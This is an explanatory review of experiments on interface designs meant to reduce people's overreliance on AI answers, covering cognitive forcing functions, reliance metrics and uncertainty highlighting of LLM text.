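# Interface designs that reduce overreliance on AI answers, and the evidence for them

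## What overreliance is and how experiments measure it

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's answer when that answer is wrong. These systems are now mostly large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that an LLM had made up. A more everyday example is a programmer who accepts suggested code containing a security flaw that she knows enough to spot.

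The opposite failure is underreliance, which means rejecting a correct AI answer that would have improved one's own. Automation researchers have treated the two as a pair for decades (Parasuraman and Riley called them "misuse" and "disuse" in 1997). Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and relying on one's own judgment when it is wrong. This is hard because the user usually doesn't know whether the AI is right.

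Interface designers have tried to reduce overreliance by making people answer before the AI does, highlighting passages that may be unreliable, putting the system's uncertainty into words, adding explanations or warnings, holding back the answer, or providing tools to check it. Whether any of these designs works depends a good deal on how we define success. How often people accept wrong answers is a poor measure on its own, though it is the obvious one.

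### Reliance is an act, trust is an attitude

Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of the other party. The two often go together, but other factors also affect reliance. Someone with a tight deadline may follow a system she distrusts, and someone who trusts a system may still check its answer when the stakes are high.

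Measured trust in an AI system is only moderately linked to reliance on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores for trusting an AI system correlated with their tendency to follow its advice at r = 0.425, which means the scores account for about 18 percent of the variation in behavior. One participant in the same work described how distrust led to checking: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

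A design that lowers people's trust ratings may not change which AI answers they accept, and a design that people rate as trustworthy may be doing harm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behavior. Twenty of them also collected ratings of things like trust, confidence or usefulness. Those ratings are useful, but they don't measure whether people rely on the AI appropriately.

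### Five experiments with an AI that was almost always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments, with 3,132 people in total, on how strongly AI answers influence people. All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer. Some participants, chosen at random, also had access to an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked questions on which this model nearly always fails.

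In the first experiment, people queried the live model. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in the other four the researchers showed stored answers from the model. In the last experiment, the advice appeared next to every question whether people wanted it or not, much as a search engine now puts an AI summary above its results. The table gives the share of questions on which people withheld an answer, mostly by writing "I don't know" or leaving a blank.

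| Study | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live model) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (stored answers) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (confidence ratings added) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (stakes shown at every question) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5 percent of the questions right, pooled across the studies that scored accuracy. People with AI got 9.2 percent. To my mind (and the researchers make this point too) — no: 

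as a matter of plain arithmetic, the AI did more than fill gaps. Had it only put wrong answers where people would otherwise have written "I don't know", the number of right answers would have stayed the same. It fell by two thirds, so some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. They also felt much surer. In Study 2, the only one with confidence ratings, the average went from 29.6 on a 100-point scale without AI to 75.9 with it.

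Financial stakes helped somewhat. In the conditions with stakes, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They asked the AI for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3), and those with AI got more questions right (17 percent instead of 10 in Study 2, 16 instead of 11 in Study 3, and 14 instead of 7 in Study 4). They still did much worse than people with the same stakes and no AI, who got 27 to 33 percent right. The rate of "I don't know" answers recovered by at most six percentage points.

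One explanation for overreliance is that people use mental shortcuts, taking an answer's fluency, or the mere fact that a machine produced it, as a sign that it is right. The other, which Vasconcelos and colleagues turned into a cost-benefit model, is that people weigh the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them, and often decide not to check. The ten-cent result is compatible with both, since the stakes changed people's behavior in the direction the effort explanation predicts, but the change was small and so was the incentive.

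Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was bad, following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That seems too quick. Someone whose chatbot is usually right has decent grounds for taking its word on the color of a cartoon turtle, and presumably had no idea that the researchers had picked the questions to trip the model up. (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash frequently got the same questions right, apart from one about a car.)

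If an experiment includes only wrong advice, researchers can't tell whether a remedy helps people spot the AI's mistakes or just leads them to ignore the AI altogether. To distinguish the two, they have to include correct advice as well.

### Two experimental set-ups

In the simpler set-up, the user sees the question and the AI's answer together and decides once. Researchers then measure agreement, which is how often the user's decision matches the AI's answer. This measure also counts matches that the advice didn't cause, such as when the AI recommends option B to a user who would have chosen B anyway.

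The alternative is to have the user answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again, so that researchers can count how often users change their answers. They count only cases where the first answer and the advice differ because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, reliance can't be inferred when the two already match. This is now the standard method. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it and four showed the advice from the start (some did both).

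Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice is itself an intervention. It is a standard example of a cognitive forcing function, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick judgment and makes the person reason. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) used this method in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* because they worried that paid crowdworkers with no prior interest in the questions would show artificially high overreliance if they saw the advice straight away. But the method may underestimate overreliance among people who paste a question into a chatbot without having thought about it.

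People who have already committed to an answer often keep it when an AI disagrees. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. In these data, underreliance was a bigger problem than overreliance. When the AI contradicted people's initial judgment, they adopted its answer in only 34 percent of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong.

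In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with the AI's verdict in view. People went along with 56 to 65 percent of the wrong verdicts, depending on how much the display showed. The tasks differ and some of that agreement is coincidence, so the gap between these figures and the 20 percent in the pooled data can't be attributed to the set-up alone. But the gap does make it unwise to compare overreliance figures across the two set-ups.

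### Two rates and a ratio

With the answer-first method, researchers can compute the following from the cases where user and AI disagree:

- **RLR** (relative LLM reliance) = right advice followed / all right advice
- **RSR** (relative self-reliance) = wrong advice rejected / all wrong advice
- **Appropriate reliance ratio** = RLR / (1 − RSR)

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) defined the two rates, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. Bo and colleagues adapted them to LLMs and used all three measures to compare interface designs. Underreliance is 1 − RLR, the share of right advice that people turned down. Overreliance is 1 − RSR, the share of wrong advice that they took. The ratio compares how often people take right advice with how often they take wrong advice. At 1, they take both equally often. Above 1, they have some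 ability to tell right advice from wrong. The pooled figures from Berger and colleagues give a ratio of 0.34 / 0.20, or 1.7.

When a question has more than two options, the user and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong option to another as overreliance on their multiple-choice questions, while Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out. Such cases can't occur with two options, because exactly one of the two answers is right whenever the user and the AI disagree.

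### Why following the AI less is not enough

Suppose users disagree with an AI in 200 cases, all on two-option questions. The AI is right in 100 cases and wrong in the other 100. Users follow it 60 times when it is right and 40 times when it is wrong. They therefore make 120 correct decisions, 60 by following correct advice and 60 by rejecting wrong advice.

Now suppose a designer adds a warning or a delay, and users follow the AI less often, 45 times when it is right and 30 times when it is wrong. Overreliance falls from 40 percent to 30 percent, so a paper could truthfully report that the design reduces it. But users now make 115 correct decisions, 45 by following right answers and 70 by rejecting wrong ones, which is five fewer than before.

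| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (RLR) | 60% | 45% |
| Wrong advice rejected (RSR) | 60% | 70% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct decisions out of 200, if the AI is right in 100 | 120 | 115 |
| Correct decisions out of 200, if the AI is right in 180 | 120 | 95 |

The last row has the same users and rates but a more accurate AI. Before the design change, users take 108 of the 180 right answers and refuse 12 of the 20 wrong ones, which again makes 120 correct decisions. Afterwards they take 81 and refuse 14, which makes 95. The design now reduces correct decisions by 25, compared with five when the AI was less accurate.

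If *q* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, the share that end in a correct decision is *q* × RLR + (1 − *q*) × RSR. The design in the example gives up 15 points of RLR to gain 10 points of RSR, so it increases correct decisions only where *q* is below 0.4. *q* can differ from the AI's overall accuracy. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right 77 percent of the time overall but in only about 62 percent of the disagreements, because people had also reached many of its right answers themselves. That is still far above 40 percent, so the example design's trade-off would reduce correct decisions there.

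The used-car experiment shows the same arithmetic in the opposite direction. Mishra and colleagues compared a display showing only the AI's verdict with richer displays. The fullest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. People followed right advice 67.8 percent of the time with the barest display and 77.4 percent with the fullest, but they also followed wrong advice more often, 56.2 percent of the time with the barest and 64.6 percent with the fullest. The ratio of the first rate to the second was about 1.2 for both displays, though these are agreement rates, so this ratio is related to the one defined above but not identical to it. Accuracy rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent because the AI was right three times in four and people followed its advice more often. Across all the displays, people who overrode the AI were more than twice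 as likely to reject a right answer as to fix a wrong one. They would have scored 75 percent if they had accepted all of its advice.

A good design therefore has to improve discrimination, which is people's ability to follow the AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong. How often they follow it overall is a poor measure of that ability. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a user who follows it two thirds of the time. She gets everything right if she overrides exactly its mistakes, but only a third right if she overrides only its correct answers. Cutting reliance across the board without improving discrimination does more harm the more accurate the AI becomes.

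The ratio can also mislead, because it can be high even when users reject most of the AI's correct answers. Very wary users might follow the AI 10 times out of 100 when it is right and twice out of 100 when it is wrong. Their ratio would be 5, but they would make 108 correct decisions out of 200, fewer than the users who started at 1.5. A rise in the ratio is an improvement only if RLR has not collapsed, so the ratio needs to be read together with the two rates.

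A deeper objection is that the usual definition depends on hindsight. In the version of the example where the AI is right in 180 of 200 disagreements, a user with nothing else to go on should follow it every time. She would get 180 right, but under the usual definition she would have overrelied in all 20 cases where the AI was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the user with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best bet each time. On this definition, a user overrelies if she follows the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would.

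Guo and colleagues then ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real user does, but could choose the occasions. Any loss that remains under that constraint comes from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. The rest of the real user's shortfall, which they call discrimination loss, comes from picking the wrong occasions. This is a clearer way to think about the problem, but it requires a model of what the ideal decision-maker could have known, whereas the hindsight count requires only an answer key. Raees and Papangelis don't include it in the metrics they list from their 22 experiments.

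### The experimenter chooses the error rate

The AI's accuracy therefore matters a great deal, and in most of these experiments the researchers chose it. Bo and colleagues showed right and wrong advice equally often, and they warn against treating that rate as the performance of GPT-4o, which wrote the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used question sequences on which the AI was right 71 or 64 percent of the time. Mishra and colleagues set accuracy at 75 percent by choosing three car listings the model got right for every one it got wrong. Seven of the 22 reviewed experiments used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

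The reason is that an experiment on overreliance needs errors, and an AI that is wrong once in fifty answers will usually make none in a session of 16 questions. As a result, the figures are evidence of how people respond when an AI is wrong, not of how often current AI systems are wrong. Many of the systems are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several of the reviewed experiments used text or image classifiers from before chatbots.

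Some of these experiments' findings about people may also depend on the AI's error rate. A participant who catches the AI in an obvious mistake on the second question has a reason to be careful with the third that someone whose chatbot has been right for weeks lacks. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree as in their own result when the AI is usually correct.

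## Cognitive forcing functions: making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions came to AI design from medicine. Physicians who miss a diagnosis often have the knowledge to make it, but settle too early on a familiar pattern or put the findings together badly. Medical educators have tried teaching physicians about common errors of judgment ahead of time, through courses and simulations, and interrupting them at the moment of decision with a checklist, a pause known as a diagnostic time-out, or an instruction to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite studies in which interrupting physicians improved their accuracy more than teaching did. They knew of no interface designed specifically to reduce overreliance on AI and shown to work, so they built three.

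Buçinca and colleagues started from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). An explanation of an AI's answer helps only people who read it and consider whether it fits the case at hand. The researchers suspected that most people skip this step and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. The mere presence of an explanation can make that impression more favorable. A forcing function is meant to get people to examine the particular answer.

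### The meal experiment

The 199 participants, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. Each choice had about ten options, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient 10 percent of the time and get both choices right 1 percent of the time.

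The simulated AI was right on 75 percent of the questions. Whenever it was wrong, it had failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so it recommended replacing the one with the second most, which contained few carbohydrates on these plates. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, so participants who compared the list with the photograph could see that an ingredient was missing. This makes the test fairly favorable to any design that gets people to compare the two.

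The three forcing designs worked as follows:

- **Update:** People answered on their own, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. This keeps the suggestion from anchoring their first judgment, and a disagreement might make them curious about the AI's reasons.
- **Wait:** A message announced for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image. People could use the time to form a guess, which they could then compare with the suggestion.
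- **On demand:** The suggestion appeared only if people clicked a button. People sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, and those who ask for it may be more likely to read the explanation.

All three came with the same explanation, which gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity for the AI's top four replacements. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure. A sixth condition had no AI. Each participant did two blocks of questions, each with a different design. Each block had 12 scored questions, and the AI was wrong on three.

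| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Took the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Full answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Full answer right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Took the AI's full wrong answer | – | 30% | 26% |

When the AI was wrong, people with the explanation designs found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, against 49 percent for people with no AI. Forcing raised this to 27 percent and cut overreliance on the ingredient choice from 64 to 48 percent. The remaining participants picked a third ingredient that was also wrong, about equally often with and without forcing (26 and 27 percent). So when forcing stopped people from taking the AI's wrong ingredient, they generally chose the right one.

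That is good evidence that people noticed the mistakes, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen the AI's suggestion. On the full answer, which includes the replacement, overreliance fell from 30 to 26 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. In this experiment, waiting half a minute did about as well as answering first, but with only three wrong suggestions per person and design, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

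### Why overall performance did not improve

Across all questions, people got the full answer right 33 percent of the time with forcing and 35 percent with explanations alone, which is not a significant difference. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would raise the overall rate, but their data did not support this.

The likely reason is that forcing also led people to get fewer answers right when the AI was right. The AI was right on nine of the 12 scored questions in each block, and we can roughly estimate how people did on those nine from the published averages, which are rounded and come from a statistical model. People got about 46 percent of the full answers right with explanations alone and about 41 percent with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by six points on the three questions the AI got wrong, but lowered it by about five points on the other nine. For the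 ingredient choice alone, accuracy rose 19 points on the three questions and again fell about five points on the nine, from 72 to 67 percent, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

On the ingredient choice, forcing made people better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. With explanations alone, they agreed with the AI 72 percent of the time when it was right and nearly as often, 64 percent, when it was wrong. With forcing, the rates were 67 and 48 percent. On the full answer, agreement fell by similar amounts when the AI was right (from 46 to 41 percent) and when it was wrong (from 30 to 26 percent), which looks more like a general drop in reliance.

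One explanation for this difference is that people who realized the AI had overlooked an ingredient still had to find the best replacement for it, and the AI's explanation covered replacements for the wrong ingredient. People with no AI got the full answer right only 17 percent of the time, so this was hard to do without help. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) argues more generally that forcing functions make people consider other options, but that the system still gives them information only about its own recommendation.

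If the effects on the ingredient choice stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, forcing would help when the AI was right less than about 80 percent of the time and hurt when it was right more often. But the effects might well change with the AI's accuracy, and total accuracy isn't the right measure if one kind of mistake is much more harmful than another. For example, a hospital might accept several extra rejections of good advice to avoid one wrong drug dose.

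### Ratings, and who benefits

After each block, participants rated the system on five-point scales. They found the forcing designs more complex than the explanation designs (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these last two differences was significant. Forcing didn't make the task feel harder; the difficulty ratings were 2.84 and 2.86, well below the 3.66 from people who worked without AI.

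Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people like the most effective designs least. Apart from the complexity ratings, their evidence for this is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with systems they trusted and preferred, and those who rated the task as difficult found the right ingredient more often. But the causation could partly run the other way, since someone who has just seen the AI miss the largest item on the plate has good reason to trust it less. The paper's evidence that people dislike being forced to think is therefore weaker than its abstract suggests.

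The researchers also gave participants a four-item questionnaire on Need for Cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split them into two groups at the median score.

| | High scorers, explanations | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, explanations | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Full answer right, AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
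| Full answer right, all questions | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |

When the AI was wrong, both groups became significantly better at finding the right ingredient, but only the high scorers became significantly better at getting the full answer right. Neither group improved significantly over all the questions. With forcing, the high scorers' trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44, while the low scorers' ratings hardly changed.

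Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. They analyzed the two groups separately and found a statistically significant gain in only one, which doesn't show that the gains differ. The gains on the ingredient choice were close, at 21 and 17 points. Those who don't enjoy thinking may have caught the AI's mistakes nearly as often but had more trouble with the replacement, since they were worse at the task overall.

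People who scored high on enjoyment of thinking also overrelied on the AI. With explanations alone, they accepted its wrong ingredient 77 percent of the time, while low scorers did so 50 percent of the time. Low scorers got no more of these questions right, however, because they made more mistakes of their own.

Other researchers have since treated Need for Cognition as a basis for giving people different support. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* identifies it as a particularly relevant difference between users, partly because of the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggested stricter steps for people who get less enjoyment from thinking. They also suggested using forcing functions only on the few questions where a system predicts that doing so will improve the final decision. This second idea would avoid much of the downside on questions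 the AI gets right, but it requires a system that can predict when it is likely to be wrong.

### Leaving gaps in the explanation

A gentler way to make people think is to leave out part of the explanation so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose connections had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with either no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

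Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the benefit came mainly from making people fill in the gaps, as the theory behind the design implies, partial explanations should have worked better than full ones. In tasks like these, a full explanation may give people most of what they need to check the answer, so removing part of it makes checking harder. People with a high Need for Cognition again benefited more, this time from AI explanations in general.

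The paper suggests using partial explanations in fields such as medical diagnosis, where overreliance is dangerous. But its results imply that designers should give a full explanation instead when they can, at least for problems where people can follow it.

### Forcing functions for written text

In the meal experiment, people had to choose one option. When the AI's answer is written text, people can accept part of it, rewrite it or combine it with their own, and forcing functions have been less effective for such tasks.

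Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, asked 34 employees of a multinational company to answer questions on topics such as parental leave and travel expenses. Each participant had a company document and a draft reply from an LLM. Half of the drafts contained hallucinations, plausible statements that the document did not support. The researchers assigned each person one of three forcing functions and switched it on for four of the eight questions. One group had to write a reply before seeing the AI's draft, and another had to read the document first. The third group saw colored highlighting on the sentences in the document that most resembled the draft, which is closer to a reading aid than to a forcing function in the usual sense.

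Replies scored 5.77 on a six-point quality scale when the draft was sound and 4.34 when it contained a hallucination. None of the forcing functions significantly reduced this gap. According to the paper's introduction, forcing improved overall quality, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.079).

This is a weak test, though, because there was little overreliance to prevent. Participants used the AI's text in 92 percent of the tasks where it was sound and only 13 percent of those where it wasn't, so most of them apparently checked the document. The quality gap is also hard to interpret, since the same four questions always came with the bad drafts and may have been harder. For one of these questions, the document didn't contain the answer, so the best reply was to admit this and refer the employee to a manager.

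Some people who used a bad draft added it to a correct answer. When asked about booking a hotel for personal travel, the AI wrongly approved the use of the corporate credit card. One final reply began with that approval, then explained that employees should pay with their personal card. Someone writing a reply can include both answers even when they contradict each other, whereas someone who has answered first in a multiple-choice task must either keep her answer or give it up.

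Writing first didn't always stop people from adopting the AI's text, either. One participant initially replied, reasonably, that they did not have the information, but submitted a version of the AI's unsupported draft after seeing it. The group that sometimes had to write first also tended to rely on the AI more when writing first wasn't required. Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that these participants were saving effort.

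Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) moved the forcing function earlier, to the plan that many AI tools now show users before or alongside the finished work. A mistake in the plan usually carries over into the result. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or analyzing product reviews, each with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced in advance. They had planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Participants had to judge whether the work was ready to use and give feedback on it.

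Before giving their final judgment, one group had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in proposing it. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

People who looked for assumptions overrelied least, and people who answered the "what if" questions overrelied most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked the button. The experiment therefore shows that one prompt was better than the other, but not that either was better than no prompt. The assumptions group also rejected sound plans least often, though this could be chance. If the pattern held up, it would mean that looking for assumptions made people better at telling sound plans from flawed ones, not just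 more suspicious.

The same paper also reports an analysis that adjusts for differences among participants and tasks. In that analysis, the assumptions group gave significantly less accurate feedback than the group with no prompt, although the assumptions group ranked first in the unadjusted figures. The adjustment reverses the entire ranking of the four groups. It also reverses the results for the tasks, since people did worse on plans with errors in the unadjusted figures but better in the adjusted ones. This pattern suggests that the adjusted model may have counted mistakes instead of correct answers, in which case it would favor the assumptions prompt over no prompt. As published, the two analyses contradict each other, so they don't establish whether the prompt helps.

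People who did both exercises rated them as more helpful than people who did only one, but they didn't detect significantly more errors. They also found the exercises more mentally demanding than the assumptions group did. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried the single prompts, six preferred looking for assumptions and four preferred the "what if" questions. One person complained that the "what if" questions "interrupted my thought process", although forcing functions are largely meant to do that.

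### Few trials with professionals

Most of this evidence comes from people doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Expertise does not prevent overreliance, though professionals might need less forcing because they know more and have more at stake. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers first showed them ten correct suggestions to build up the system's credibility. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

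Few randomized trials have tested forcing functions on professionals, and the clearest one did not involve AI. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW on doctors and other medical professionals, using ten short patient descriptions that the researchers had written to provoke typical errors. After each case, the checklist prompted participants to ask whether they were sure, look for missing information, consider the opposite and think about the worst case.

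The checklist made no measurable difference. Participants who used it solved 2.8 cases on average and the others 3.1, and the confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about half a case. The trial had only 76 participants, fewer than planned, because about three quarters of the recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers. Those who used the checklist didn't take significantly longer, so it may not have slowed them down. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people just clicked through it.

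In interviews with 20 medical students and doctors, those who tried the checklist liked it, and the researchers thought it made their plans for treating patients safer. This forcing function was popular but did not improve accuracy, the reverse of the trade-off Buçinca and colleagues describe.

Another option is to change the form of the advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the situation, their choices stayed as unbiased as they were without AI. Like a forcing function, this design gives people no ready-made decision to accept,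 though it isn't one in the strict sense because it doesn't interrupt them.

### How much it means that thinking helps

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman raises a more basic doubt about this research in a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. Her first reaction is disappointment when she reads that interrupting people improves their decisions. If a pause is enough to fix the problem, she argues, then people weren't really deliberating before, and the research has mostly shown that they weren't paying attention. She thinks the harder problems are those where people reason carefully but start from mistaken beliefs or intuitions, which an interruption does little to correct.

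Her doubt applies especially to online experiments. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for mostly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. Among the rest, some of the benefit of forcing may have come from slowing down crowdworkers who wanted to finish quickly. If so, we can infer less from the result about accountants or nurses who have their own reasons to get the answer right.

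There are decent replies, some of which Hullman makes herself. A simple pause may have a large effect compared with other remedies, and it is better to credit the pause for the improvement than an elaborate explanation that happened to come with it. A commenter on her post adds that interrupting oneself isn't easy, and recalls driving 45 minutes to work without paying attention.

The results also suggest that attention is only part of the problem. With forcing, people in the meal experiment still found the right ingredient about half as often as people without AI when its suggestion was wrong. The two prompts in the writing experiment both interrupted people, yet one led to significantly more overreliance than the other, so it seems to matter what the interruption asks people to think about. (The assumptions prompt also offered people possible answers to choose from, which may have worked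 as hints.)

Hullman's most useful idea is to treat a plain interruption as a baseline. Researchers could measure how much people improve when something simply makes them pay attention, then measure how much a new explanation or display adds. The meal experiment can't make this comparison because all of its AI designs included explanations. It would need at least two more conditions that show the AI's suggestion without an explanation, one immediately and one after a pause.

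The same concern applies to how researchers test explanations. In some experiments, participants use the explanation to predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. Buçinca and colleagues point out that this task is itself a strong forcing function, because participants have to study the explanation to do it. An explanation that works well in such a test may help much less when people are free to skip it.

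## Highlighting the passages the AI is least sure of

A highlighting interface colors the words or sentences most likely to be wrong, much as a spell-checker underlines misspellings, so that people can concentrate on those and read the rest normally. A forcing function instead interrupts people at every answer, which led them to reject some of the AI's right answers in the meal experiment. If the highlights fall on the mistakes, people should reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones.

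### How the colors are produced

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one. Whoever runs the model can record the chosen token's probability with almost no extra computation. Software usually stores the natural logarithm of this probability, called the log probability, which is 0 for a token that was certain to come next and more negative for less likely tokens.

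Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turn these numbers into colors as follows:

1. Discard punctuation and formatting tokens.
2. Average the log probabilities of the pieces of each word. ("Uncertainty" might consist of the tokens "un", "certain" and "ty".)
3. Convert the average into an uncertainty score, 1 − exp(average log probability).
4. Color the word's background red, darker for higher scores.
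5. Let the reader set a threshold, so that only words scoring above it stand out.

If a word's average log probability is −0.5, its uncertainty score is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 0.39. A word with an average of −1 scores about 0.63. With the threshold at 0.5, only the second word turns red.

Suppose the three pieces of "uncertainty" have log probabilities of −1.2, −0.2 and −0.1. Their average is −0.5, so the word scores 0.39. Without averaging, the word would score 0.78, because the probability of all three pieces in a row is exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. Averaging keeps long words from looking doubtful just because they have more pieces. But it also dilutes a low probability at the first piece when later pieces merely complete the word, which could hide the model's uncertainty about a name whose first few letters determine the rest.

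### Unlikely words and wrong facts

A token probability is the chance that the model writes a particular token next, not the chance that the resulting statement is true. A word can be unlikely because several others would have done just as well. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give the example of naming a new variable in a program. Many names are acceptable, so each gets a low probability, and a programmer may mistake the resulting highlight for a warning about a bug.

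The same thing happens in prose. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." The word "physicist" is correct but gets a moderate uncertainty score because it was not the most predictable continuation. The actual mistake is the year, since Curie shared the physics prize in 1903.

The opposite problem occurs when the model produces a false statement with high probability. It may then repeat the mistake every time someone asks, and a highlighter based on token probabilities will not mark it.

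Zhang and colleagues score spans, which are stretches of text that each make one checkable claim. In their example, "Polish physicist" scores 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81. A single score for the whole sentence would be 0.52, and readers couldn't tell from it which part to check.

To get training data, the researchers had an LLM answer each question once normally and 20 more times with settings that make the text more varied. Another LLM then judged whether each of the 20 answers supported or contradicted each claim in the first one. A claim's uncertainty is the share of answers addressing it that contradicted it. They then trained a small add-on network to predict this share from the original model's internal activations, so an interface doesn't need to generate 20 extra answers each time.

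Five annotators checked 2,000 of these spans against outside sources and found 18.6 percent of them wrong. We can use the error rates that Zhang and colleagues report to estimate how many errors an interface would highlight if it marked the most uncertain fifth of the spans.

| How the interface picks 400 spans to highlight | Wrong spans highlighted | Wrong spans left plain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74 | 298 |
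| Token entropy | 129 | 243 |
| SPANUQ | 204 | 168 |

Token entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over the possible next tokens, is closely related to token probability. It does better than chance, but about two thirds of its highlights would be false alarms. With SPANUQ, about half of the highlighted spans would be wrong, which seems enough to justify a reader's attention, but so would about a tenth of the spans left unhighlighted.

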